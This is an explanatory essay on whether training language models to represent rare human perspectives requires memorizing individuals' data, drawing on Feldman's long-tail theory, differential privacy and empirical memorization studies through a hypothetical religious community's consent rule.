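# Does representing rare human perspectives in trained models require memorizing individuals?

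## What would it mean for a model to represent a rare view, or to memorize a person?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text from an enormous number of people. Most opinions in that text recur in thousands of documents by writers who have never met. A rare perspective is a set of values or experiences shared by so few people that only a handful of training examples express it. Each rare perspective accounts for a tiny part of the data, but there are many of them. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many rare kinds of example that together make up a large share of a dataset.

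Pluralistic alignment and privacy research both deal with the long tail, and their aims may conflict there. Pluralistic alignment tries to train models that serve people with different values instead of one average person. Privacy research tries to keep a model from revealing facts about the people whose writing it was trained on. When a model learns a view from the writing of one or two people, learning the view can be hard to separate from learning about those people. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the best accuracy on long-tailed data can require a model to memorize its rare examples, and the leading formal definition of privacy limits how much a model can memorize.

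In a hypothetical case, a religious community of 300 people holds that a patient's signature is not enough for surgery, and that the patient must also consent aloud before two elders. No scholar or journalist has described the rule, but one member has published twelve posts on a public health forum. One post explains the rule through the story of her brother's hernia operation, including the name of the hospital, the month and the argument with the surgeon. A developer collects the forum along with much of the web, and those twelve posts become the model's only source on the rule. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call people in her position data subjects, and point out that many of them supply training data without agreeing to it or even knowing.

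### Four senses of "represent"

A developer who promises that the model represents this community could mean several different things. The weakest is that the model can report that the view exists. When asked whether any religious groups have their own rules on surgical consent, it might mention one that wants elders present, but it may get every further detail wrong.

Predicting how the view's holders would answer new questions is harder. The posts don't discuss whether a member would accept a vaccination with no elders in the room, or whether a member could consent by telephone. To predict well, the model must give the answers most of the 300 members would give, but it has read only one member's posts, and nothing in them shows whether she is typical or has long disagreed with the other 299.

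A model can also speak from the view when asked. If a member wants help with a letter to a hospital, the model writes it as someone who holds the rule would, while a model without this ability would explain the rule politely as an outsider. Finally, a model can give the view its true share among all views. If it imitates the answers of a country of 300 million people, it should give the community's answer about once in a million responses.

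*Position*, a proposed roadmap for pluralistic alignment (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), defines three forms of pluralism that roughly match these senses: Overton, steerable and distributional.

An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question with all the reasonable answers to it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. To include the community's answer to a new question, the model has to predict it. But the definition of "reasonable" is a problem for small groups. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Evidence does not settle who should witness a patient's consent, and 300 people are not a significant swath of any country. One procedure they propose is to survey a population, group the replies into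 clusters and drop those below a minimum level of support. A model could pass that test without ever mentioning the elders. The community's answer would be included only if the surveyors chose a much smaller population, such as the town where the community lives.

Steerable pluralism fits the sense of speaking from a view. The model receives a question and an attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response must be consistent with that attribute or follow from it. The definition allows for rare views, but someone has to include the community in the list of attributes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that attributes drawn too broadly hide differences among the people they describe. A model steered to "religious conservative" might satisfy its testers and still give our member the wrong answer, that her signature is enough. A fluent letter can also have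 the right tone and misstate the rule, so a faithful letter depends on accurate prediction.

A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen reference population is. This is the sense of true share, and it requires almost nothing for a tiny group in a large population. *VITAL* (2025), a set of health questions for testing pluralistic alignment, scores the steerable form by how often the response keeps to the requested attribute, and the distributional form by Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a community of 300 people in a population of 300 million gives one answer to a yes-or-no question and everybody else gives the other. A model that never gives the community's answer is then at a distance of about 0.0007 from the true distribution, which is too small for any practical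 test to detect. If the reference population is the community itself, the definition is much harder to meet, because the model must reproduce the split of opinion among 300 people though it has read only one of them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the target population, and that the choice is not obvious for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Four senses of "memorize"

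The meaning of "memorize" is even less settled. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found many partly conflicting definitions. Some earlier researchers had equated memorization with overfitting, which occurs when a model keeps improving on its training data during training while getting worse on new data. Usynin and colleagues reject this because overfitting is measured as an average over the whole dataset, so it can't show which examples a model has memorized. Memorizing some examples can also make a model better on new ones. Four other meanings matter for the forum posts.

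Label memorization means that a model gives the right answer on a training example only because that example was in the training data. Feldman turned this into a number. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, and let example i consist of an input x and its correct answer, or label, y. Then

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[model trained on D answers y to x] − Pr[model trained on D without i answers y to x]

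Training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so each probability is measured across many possible training runs. Suppose the question is "A member of this congregation has signed the form; may the surgeon go ahead?" and the right answer according to the community is no. Models trained on data that includes the post about the hernia operation answer no 90 percent of the time. Models trained on the same data without the post answer no 5 percent of the time, because a signature is enough almost everywhere else. The score is the difference, 0.85, and Feldman regards a label as memorized once its score passes a fixed level such as 0.5. A common opinion scores close to zero even if the model reliably gets it right, because the model would have learned the same thing from thousands of other documents.

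The score is calculated for a single example, but a person may have written several. If three of the member's posts explained the rule, removing any one would change little, because the model could still learn it from the other two. Each post would score near zero even though the model depended entirely on her for the rule.

Data memorization is the information, in bits, that a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it holds about the population they came from. If the region has sixteen hospitals, all equally likely, and someone could learn from the model which one her brother had his operation in, then the model holds four bits about that post, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one hospital in sixteen. The post could also help teach the model that English speakers put the adjective before the noun, but that is a fact about the population, so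 it adds no bits.

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce training text, and it is what most people have in mind when they hear that a chatbot has memorized something. Researchers differ on how much help the attacker may have. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions. A text is "extractable" if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model generate it exactly. It is "discoverably memorized" if the model completes it word for word when given the passage that precedes it in the training data. Looser definitions accept a near copy within a set number of edits of the original.

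In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's text uses a model to work out whether that text was in its training set. A simple method, one of several that Xiong and colleagues describe, measures the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the text, and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was used in training. A refinement subtracts the loss of a second model, so that text isn't flagged merely because it is easy to predict. For posts on a public forum, the discovery may do little harm. If the same story had come from a clinic's files, membership alone would reveal that she or her brother had been a patient there.

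The forum posts show how label memorization can occur without extraction. Suppose the developer trains a model that can output only "yes" or "no". It can have a score of 0.85 on the question about the signature, but no prompt will make it print the name of the hospital. A chatbot can output any text, but it can still memorize the label without being able to reproduce the post, because answering the question takes only one fact from a post of several hundred words. An attacker who types in the post's opening lines may get back a fluent story about a different operation in a different town, with the elders present but none of the member's own sentences. Extraction can also occur without label memorization. If ten thousand web pages print the same prayer, a model may recite it perfectly, and deleting one of those pages from the training data would make no difference.

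Membership inference is harder to rule out. An attacker who knows the two percentages can ask the model about the signature and guess that the post was in the data whenever the answer is no. That guess is right in 90 percent of the cases where the developer used the post and wrong in 5 percent of the cases where the developer did not. The difference between these rates equals the memorization score. The attack assumes that the model could have learned the rule only from this post, which is often reasonable for a rare view.

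### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, or DP, is a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data barely changes the distribution of models that training might produce. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the condition for a randomized procedure K, which here is the training procedure. For every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and every set S of possible outcomes,

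Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so a record cannot raise or lower the chance of any outcome by more than a factor of exp(ε), where ε is the privacy budget. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. A common looser version adds a very small constant, δ, to the right-hand side. In the signature example, if ε is 1, a model that outputs "no" 5 percent of the time without the post could output it at most 14 percent of the time with the post, so a memorization score of 0.85 would be impossible.

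A smaller ε means more privacy but less accurate responses (Dwork and Roth, 2014, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*). Mathematics does not determine which value is right. Dwork calls the choice "a social question", and a complicated one, because the privacy loss adds up when multiple analyses use the same person's data.

The inequality also leaves open what a "record" is. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *unit of privacy* as the choice of what makes two datasets neighbours. For a language model, the unit might be a short sequence of text, a document or everything one person wrote. Under *event-level privacy*, another entry in the glossary, neighbouring datasets differ in a single event, such as one transaction or, on the forum, one post. This protects each of the member's posts separately, but for all twelve together the guarantee at ε = 1 weakens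 to ε = 12, where the factor is about 160,000 and the limit hardly restrains anything. With the person as the unit, ε = 1 covers all twelve at once. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a NIST draft that a final version replaced in March 2025, cautions that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ, so the member learns very little from a value of ε if the developer doesn't name the unit.

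DP limits what a model learns from a person's data, but not what the model or its users learn about that person by other routes. Dwork illustrates the difference with a parable in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker named Mary then pays higher insurance premiums. Her premiums would rise whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation, and DP does not try to prevent it. Dwork and Roth accept that people know more about the smoker after the study, but deny that the study leaked the smoker's information. An older, stricter goal was that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) showed that no general method can achieve this goal, and that even someone who is not in the database can lose privacy through it.

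Another member of the community, who has never posted anything, is in Mary's position. A hospital manager learns about the elders from the model, guesses from her address that she belongs to the congregation, and moves her down the surgical list to avoid trouble. This is group-level harm because it reaches people through information a model has learned about their group, whether or not the model was trained on their own data.

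The parable fits the woman who did post much less well. Mary's premiums rise even without her data because thousands of other smokers support the finding. Without the one member who posted, the model would have no finding about her community at all. Everything it learns about the group comes from her, so a guarantee with the person as its unit treats the community's rule much as it treats the name of the hospital, as something that must leave almost no trace. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project, in *Differential Privacy*, emphasizes that the guarantee holds however eccentric a person's details are. Dwork writes that it limits the ability to inflict harm "(or good, for that matter)" by using a person's data. If the member posted in the hope that doctors, and perhaps chatbots, would come to understand her community, DP limits what they can learn from her post as strictly as it limits what an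 intruder can. DP also happens to protect the woman who never posted, but only until enough members write about the rule that a model would learn it without any one of them.

### Which question is being asked

Whether representing rare perspectives requires memorizing individuals is therefore several questions, which may have different answers. A model could learn that the view exists from one sentence by a visiting anthropologist, without any member's data. To represent the view in proportion to the number of people who hold it, a model needs a count of those people, which the twelve posts cannot supply even if it memorizes them completely. None of the four senses of "represent" requires reproducing anyone's words, so if representing a rare view does make people's words extractable, the cause must be how models learn, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

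Representing a rare view is most likely to require memorization when "representing" means prediction and "memorization" means label memorization. The community's rule about signatures does not follow from anything else in the training data, so a model has to learn it from the one post that contains it to answer correctly. Feldman's argument concerns this case. Feldman also has to explain why a learner should memorize a lone odd example, since it may just as well be a mistake, a joke or the opinion of one person whom nobody else will ever resemble.

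## Why would a learner have to memorize its rarest examples?

Classical statistical methods avoid fitting a lone odd example. A learner that adjusts its model to every oddity reproduces the accidents of its training data, so these methods add a penalty for complexity that outweighs the benefit of fitting an outlier. Modern neural networks, however, typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80 percent of new examples right, as Feldman points out. Such a large gap indicates heavy memorization, because the average memorization score across a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. Yet engineers choose their training methods for accuracy on new examples. Feldman's explanation is that when data have a long tail, the most accurate learner has to memorize useless examples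 along with useful ones.

### A mixture of subpopulations

In Feldman's setup, the data are a mixture of N subpopulations. In a collection of bird photographs, one subpopulation might be herons in flight and another owls seen up close through leaves. All members of a subpopulation have the same correct label, and a subpopulation's frequency is its share of all the data. A developer draws n examples at random, trains a model on them and tests it on fresh draws from the same mixture.

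Each subpopulation receives its frequency at random from a list of possible values, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to one. Even a learner that had the whole list could not tell in advance which subpopulations are common. For many subpopulations, the learner also cannot work out the label from the labels of the others, perhaps because the labels follow no pattern or because no feasible computation would find the pattern. For example, the practice of other congregations gives no hint of the rule about the two elders.

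If a learner cannot guess a label, only memorization will let it get the example right. This follows from rearranging the definition of the memorization score for example i in dataset D:

Pr[model trained on D gets i wrong] = Pr[model trained on D without i gets i wrong] − mem(A, D, i)

Models trained with the post about the hernia operation get the question about the signature wrong 10 percent of the time. If the post's memorization score were zero instead of 0.85, they would get it wrong 95 percent of the time, even though their training data contains the answer. Penalizing a model for getting such examples wrong therefore penalizes it for not memorizing them.

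### What a missed singleton costs

A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. Feldman proved that for every learning procedure A,

expected error of A ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong]

Here opt is the lowest expected error that any learner could reach with n examples. It is above zero because some subpopulations never turn up in the training data. The price of each missed singleton is

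τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency α has a chance of nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of turning up exactly once in n draws. The formula weights every possible frequency by that chance and takes the average (the factor n cancels). So τ₁ is the frequency one should expect a subpopulation to have after seeing it exactly once.

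The proof sums the error over subpopulations, each contributing its frequency times the chance that the model gets it wrong. For subpopulations missing from the training data, a learner does best by giving the most likely label, and the errors that remain make up opt. A subpopulation seen once has expected frequency τ₁ whatever its label, because frequencies and labels are independent in this setup. Each one the model gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to the error, and better answers elsewhere cannot offset this. The full theorem has similar penalties, τ₂, τ₃ and so on, for subpopulations seen twice, three times or more, but a learner can often fit those without memorizing any one example, since another example has the same label.

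The best learner therefore fits every example it has seen. It doesn't need the list of frequencies to do this, and the result holds for each possible dataset as well as on average.

### Why one example cannot settle the matter

Whether a singleton is worth fitting depends on how common its subpopulation is. Feldman calls a subpopulation "atypical" if its frequency is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so another n draws would contain about one more example of it on average. An "outlier" comes from a subpopulation so rare that it almost certainly won't appear again, so memorizing the outlier brings no benefit. But singletons of both kinds appear exactly once in the training data, and a learner can't tell them apart from that data alone.

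In one of Feldman's examples, if n = 1,000, half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand each, and the other half comes from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. Among 1,000 training examples, about 184 will be the only one from their one-in-a-thousand subpopulation. About 500 more will come from one-in-a-million subpopulations, almost none of which appears twice. The learner then has about 684 singletons, and only the first 184, or 27 percent, are worth fitting.

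If the learner had a list of the outliers, it could ignore all 500 and lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Without the list, every singleton has the same expected value, 0.27/n, and getting 500 of them wrong would lose more than 13 percentage points. Fitting the outliers doesn't reduce accuracy in this setup, because an answer memorized for one subpopulation has no effect on the others, so the learner has no reason to be selective if accuracy is the only goal.

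Outliers in this sense have correct labels, but Feldman extends the theorem to cover labels that are mistakes or jokes. Failing to fit a singleton then adds to the expected error τ₁ times a confidence margin, which is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. While the margin is positive, the best learner still fits the label, so it will memorize some wrong labels too. But if the dataset has many other examples from the same subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

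The margin should be comfortable on standard image benchmarks, where few labels are wrong. It is less certain for unusual opinions on a public forum. Suppose the rest of the data suggests that 5 percent of congregations like this one require more than a signature, and that 10 percent of posts are jokes, lies or misunderstandings that reverse the true answer. A single post reporting an extra requirement then has only a 32 percent chance of being true, and the most accurate learner disregards it. If just 1 percent of posts are unreliable, the chance rises to 84 percent, and the learner should memorize the post. So the theorem doesn't require a learner to believe every isolated report. In this simple case, the break-even point is where errors are exactly as common as the view itself, so the rarer a view is, the cleaner the data must be before one example is enough.

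Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory lumps together atypical examples and noise. They compare a photograph of a lobster that is hard to see against a cluttered background with a photograph of a crab mislabeled "lobster". Both may be hard for a network, but the first calls for better feature learning and the second for a corrected label. The objection is fair, though it limits the theorem more than it refutes it. A learner that has only the dataset cannot tell the two cases apart, but a person can by looking at the picture, just as a researcher could check the rule by calling the congregation. Such outside information would let the learner avoid memorizing flukes and errors, but it would still have to memorize the hernia post, because even after the researcher confirmed the rule, no other training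 example would contain it.

### The Zipf case

To put realistic numbers on the bound, Feldman uses the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, the most common one supplies almost 9 percent of the data and the rarest supplies about one example in 570,000. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17 percent, or 8,500, will be singletons. The expected error added by each singleton the model fails to fit, τ₁, is about 0.47/n, or one in 106,000, so a singleton's subpopulation is on average about five times as common as the rarest.

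Suppose there are ten equally common labels, and a learner does no better than chance on the singletons. It gets nine-tenths of them wrong and loses 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15 percent here, so failing to memorize raises the error to about 22 percent. With two labels, guessing is right more often, so failing to memorize adds about 4 points to the best possible error rate of 8.5 percent.

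Most singletons contribute little to this loss. Under the same distribution, the 29 percent that come from subpopulations with a frequency of 0.5/n or more account for about two-thirds of the loss. The learner memorizes the rest mainly because it cannot tell them apart from that 29 percent.

Memorization cannot prevent the best learner's remaining errors, which come from subpopulations with no training examples. These subpopulations supply about 17 percent of new cases, which matches the share of singletons because the share of examples seen once is a standard estimate of the share of cases not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this relation to text generation. It derives a lower bound on a language model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from the fraction of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data, excluding those whose response is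 "I don't know".

The bound also depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, and all the rare ones are far rarer than that, a learner can ignore every singleton with almost no loss of accuracy, even if singletons make up much of the data. A forum would be like this if every opinion on it was held either by thousands of people or by one eccentric. The case for memorizing therefore depends on there being a middle range of views that few people hold but that will come up again. There is evidence of such a range in images. Feldman cites an analysis of SUN, a collection of photographs with detailed human annotations, which found long tails in both the number of examples per type of object and the ways in which a bus or a person is partly hidden from view.

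### From one example to its whole subpopulation

The argument so far has assumed that a model that answers a training example correctly will also be correct on everything else in that example's subpopulation. This assumption needs support for real photographs or text, because a model will almost never see exactly the same input again. A developer could train an excellent classifier and then alter its answers on only the exact training images without changing its accuracy on new images. Fitting a training example therefore helps on new inputs only if the answer carries over to similar examples.

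Feldman calls this property subpopulation coupling. It compares how often models trained on the dataset give each possible answer to a training example and to a random new member of its subpopulation. If the subpopulation has one example in the training data, the two sets of probabilities may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. At λ₁ = 1, the models give each answer with the same probability in both cases. Under coupling, the bound holds with τ₁ multiplied by λ₁, so at λ₁ = 0.5 the loss of 7 points in the Zipf case would shrink to about 3.5. For the community, coupling means that a model that learned from the hernia post that a signature is not enough will give the same answer about a knee operation.

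Coupling comes from how a learning method interacts with the geometry of the data, and the learner needs no explicit knowledge of the subpopulations. The simplest case is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If all members of a subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything outside it, one training example determines the label given to all of them, and λ₁ = 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for a class of linear classifiers when the data have many more dimensions than examples and different subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. There is no proof for deep neural networks, but Feldman argues that they probably show coupling too because they share some properties of both methods.

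A memorized example may be useful beyond its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example combines a few features, some common and some very rare, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. They proved that if a learner fits its training data as closely as it can, it will recover certain features it has seen only once. It can then handle inputs that combine several of these features, even if no training example did. If the labels contain random noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t such features is at most about σ²t, because the noise from each memorized example adds up.

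A similar experiment trained neural networks to predict the sum of the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the training data also included characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each class of character appearing exactly once. Networks that memorized their training data could handle new inputs containing two of these characters. Networks that could not memorize, because of a strong penalty on large weights, did much worse. So did networks that processed all three images as a single input, which shows that the architecture must also allow the pieces to be recombined. The experiment is weak evidence about a model's ability to combine two of a community's rare rules, because the values in these tasks simply add up, while rules about consent and blood transfusion, for example, might interact in more complex ways.

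### Testing the theory on photographs

The theorem describes a hypothetical distribution of frequencies that nobody can observe directly, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested its predictions about real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs, the smaller CIFAR-100, and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

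Measuring memorization directly would require retraining a network many times without each example, which means millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Instead, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training images, so any given image was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorization score, and the same 2,000 models can be used for every image. For CIFAR-100 and MNIST, they trained 4,000 models per dataset.

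About 32 percent of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and wrong labels, as the theory predicts. Removing that 32 percent from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32 percent lowered it by about 2.6. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but the memorized set includes all the worst labels, which don't help the network, and about a third of any random set is also memorized images. Feldman and Zhang think removing the random set matters less because most of its images are easy ones that the network could do without.

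This comparison shows that the memorized images are useful as a group. The theory also predicts that many of them each improve accuracy on a few similar new images, and that most of those new images depend on only one training image. Feldman and Zhang defined the influence of a training image on a test image as how much including the training image in the data raises accuracy on the test image. They searched for same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

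| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images that depend on one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 test images depended significantly on a single training image. MNIST has few pairs in which a test image depends significantly on a training image. This also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

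The clearest result comes from CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the high-influence pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from about 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from about 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images had helped almost only with the few test images that resembled them, as one would expect if each represented a small subpopulation.

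The pairs with an influence above 0.4 are less interesting than they look, because the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same session. CIFAR-100 is known for having many near duplicates. The equivalent on the forum would be a second post by the same member about the same operation. Memorizing her first post would help a model predict the second, but not the views of the other 299 members. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

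To find where in the network memorization happens, Feldman and Zhang took a CIFAR-100 network trained on all the images and retrained only its last layer on random subsets of them. Just 38 images had a memorization score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization must therefore happen in the earlier layers, which have already placed an odd image close to others of its class, so a developer could not remove it by replacing the last layer.

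### An early test on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) were the first to test the theory on language. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions and answers from the website Yahoo! Answers by topic. They estimated memorization with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving an example slightly less weight in training. They chose this method over Feldman and Zhang's estimator because it let them easily calculate how much each word contributes to an example's memorization score.

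Zheng and Jiang used the sentiment labels on individual phrases in the film reviews to measure how typical each review was. On average, 23 percent of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, compared with 36 percent in the most memorized tenth of those reviews and 15 percent in the least memorized tenth. A highly memorized negative review might praise a film's premise at length before condemning the rest, and the model had to memorize especially the words of praise, because they pointed to the wrong label.

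Removing the most memorized 30 percent of the film reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30 percent. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. These results agree with those for images, but they are weaker evidence because the training sets had at most 10,000 examples and Zheng and Jiang retrained only the top layers of the model. They also did not look for new texts whose classification depends on a single training text, which was the most persuasive part of the work on photographs.

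### Suppressing memorization during training

All these experiments removed examples from the data. Keeping an example but preventing the network from memorizing it is closer to what the theorem describes. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer, or head, to predict that label from the network's internal representation of the image. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the head can succeed only if the representation contains enough detail to identify individual images. On ImageNet, the head predicted about 70 percent of the random labels, although the rest of the network had trained only on the real ones. To suppress memorization, Becker and colleagues penalized the network whenever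 the head succeeded.

They applied this penalty to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training images. With memorization suppressed, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes improved. On the full ImageNet, suppression raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy, partly because some test images nearly duplicate training images, so memorization helps. When Becker and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet, suppression helped only if the fraction was large. Their explanation is that a network with many examples of a class does better to rely on the features they share, but with few examples those shared features may be coincidental, and comparing a new image with a single remembered one works better.

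This pattern supports Feldman's view that memorization matters most where data are thin, but it doesn't test the theorem directly, because the network failed on a whole class of 79 images and not just on any singletons it may contain, such as the only photograph of the object from below. The penalty also targets something other than label memorization. On CIFAR-100, the head's success on an image had almost no correlation (r = 0.08) with Feldman and Zhang's memorization score. Becker and colleagues argue that the older score measures how unusual an image is, since two nearly identical images would each score low even if the network had memorized both. If the penalty and the score concern different things, the network may have failed on the small classes because the penalty destroyed fine detail that the network needed for other purposes.

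The gain on the full ImageNet doesn't refute this either. The penalty acted on the last layer, and the head's success rose in some earlier layers, so part of the memorization had moved rather than disappeared. When Becker and colleagues penalized every layer, memorization fell throughout and accuracy no longer improved. Suppressing memorization in a larger language model, RoBERTa, also brought no gain in accuracy on questions from Yahoo! Answers.

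### Subpopulations and social groups

None of these experiments involved anyone's values. The networks assigned fixed labels, mostly to photographs, and each example had a correct label that did not depend on who was asking. The theorem assumes that everyone in a subpopulation shares one label, but the 300 members of the community may disagree about consent by telephone.

Feldman describes subpopulations as products of the representation that a learning algorithm uses, often at a fairly low level, so they are not groups of people and need not match any category that a person would recognize. A network might group the hernia post with other complaints about surgeons, and put the member's post about funerals in a different subpopulation. The community would then be spread over several subpopulations, made up mostly of text by outsiders. Frequency in the theorem is also measured over data, not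 people. If all 300 members wrote about the rule every week, it could be common in the training data, while a much larger group that seldom writes might appear there only once.

In the theorem, success means accuracy averaged over all the questions a model will face, so no single rare view affects it much. In the Zipf case, a learner that misses one singleton gets about one more answer in 106,000 wrong. A developer who deleted only the hernia post would never notice the difference, although for members of the community every answer about consent might now be wrong. The 7-point difference appears only when a learner misses thousands of singletons. The theorem therefore shows that an accurate model must memorize most of its rare examples, but it gives a developer little reason to protect any particular one.

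The bound also concerns only labels. To fit the hernia post, a model needs the answer "no" and some way of recognizing which questions it applies to. The bound doesn't depend on the brother, the hospital or the argument with the surgeon.

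## Does learning from one person mean storing that person's details?

The answer "no" takes up one bit, but recognizing which questions it applies to may take far more. The model has only the hernia post to learn from, and the post mixes the rule with the details of one operation. Anyone who knew the community would see that the rule concerns the elders and the spoken consent. A learner that has only the post can't rule out that the rule applies just to men, just at that hospital or just in a month of fasting. The safest course is to compare each new question with the post in every respect, which requires keeping the whole post. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks make this kind of storage unavoidable. In those tasks, label memorization, which might have needed only one bit, also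 requires data memorization.

### One example per cluster

Their main illustration is an artificial labeling task. Each example is a list of d yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many clusters, which correspond to Feldman's subpopulations. Each cluster has a small set of fixed features whose values all its members share. These features and their values are chosen at random, separately for each cluster. Every other feature is set by a new coin flip for each member. The learner sees n examples labeled with their clusters and must then name the cluster of each new example. It is given the process that generates the clusters, but not which features are fixed in any of them.

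Brown and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 features, 500 examples and 500 equally common clusters, with about 17 percent of the features fixed in each cluster. Two members of the same cluster agree on all 170 fixed features and, by chance, on about half of the other 830, or about 585 in total. Members of different clusters agree on about 500. A learner can therefore label a new example by finding the training example that matches it on the most features. By a rough calculation, this method fails only about 1 percent of the time if the right cluster appears in the training data.

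However, a single example doesn't show which 170 features matter. If the learner saved space by discarding a random half of the features, two examples from the same cluster would agree on about 292 of the remaining 500, and two from different clusters on about 250. Chance variation would often hide that difference, and the error rate would rise to about 20 percent. The learner has to compare each new example with hundreds of clusters, and one false match is enough to give the wrong label. Recognizing a single cluster would take much less storage, because an occasional false match would do little harm.

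Brown and colleagues proved that no cleverer method avoids this cost. For every learner whose error rate is close enough to the best possible,

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

where X is the training data, M is the trained model and P is a complete description of the population. Writing down the whole dataset takes about nd bits, and Ω(nd) means at least some constant fraction of that, however large n and d become. The result holds for any training method and any type of model.

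For clusters, the proven fraction of a singleton's bits that a model must store is well below one, where a singleton is the only example from its cluster. With as many equally common clusters as examples, about 37 percent of the examples are singletons, and the method of proof cannot show that a model stores more than about 72 percent of their bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure approaches 100 percent as the model approaches the best possible accuracy.

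They did prove this stronger result for a second task, a simplified version of what language models do. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of d bits. A training example is a copy of the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point and with some bits miscopied. The learner has to predict the next bit of another such copy. That copy may stop at any position, so the learner may need any bit of the one copy it has seen, and it can't tell the miscopied bits from the correct ones. A learner close to the best accuracy therefore has to store almost all of the copy, errors included.

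### What conditioning on P removes

The measure in the theorem is a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of an observer who knows everything about the population but has never seen the training data. In the cluster task, she knows every fixed feature of every cluster. In the forum case, she knows the community's rule, how its members tend to write and which hospitals they use. The first term is her uncertainty about the actual posts, including which hospital the brother went to. The second is her remaining uncertainty after she has examined the model. The difference is how much she learned from the model.

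Conditioning on P leaves out everything the model has learned about the rule itself, since the observer already knew the rule, and what remains is data memorization. A learner that knew P in advance could ignore the training data and store a few fixed features for each cluster, which would take exponentially less space. A learner that doesn't know P needs the extra storage because it doesn't know which features matter.

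### Stored information and recoverable information

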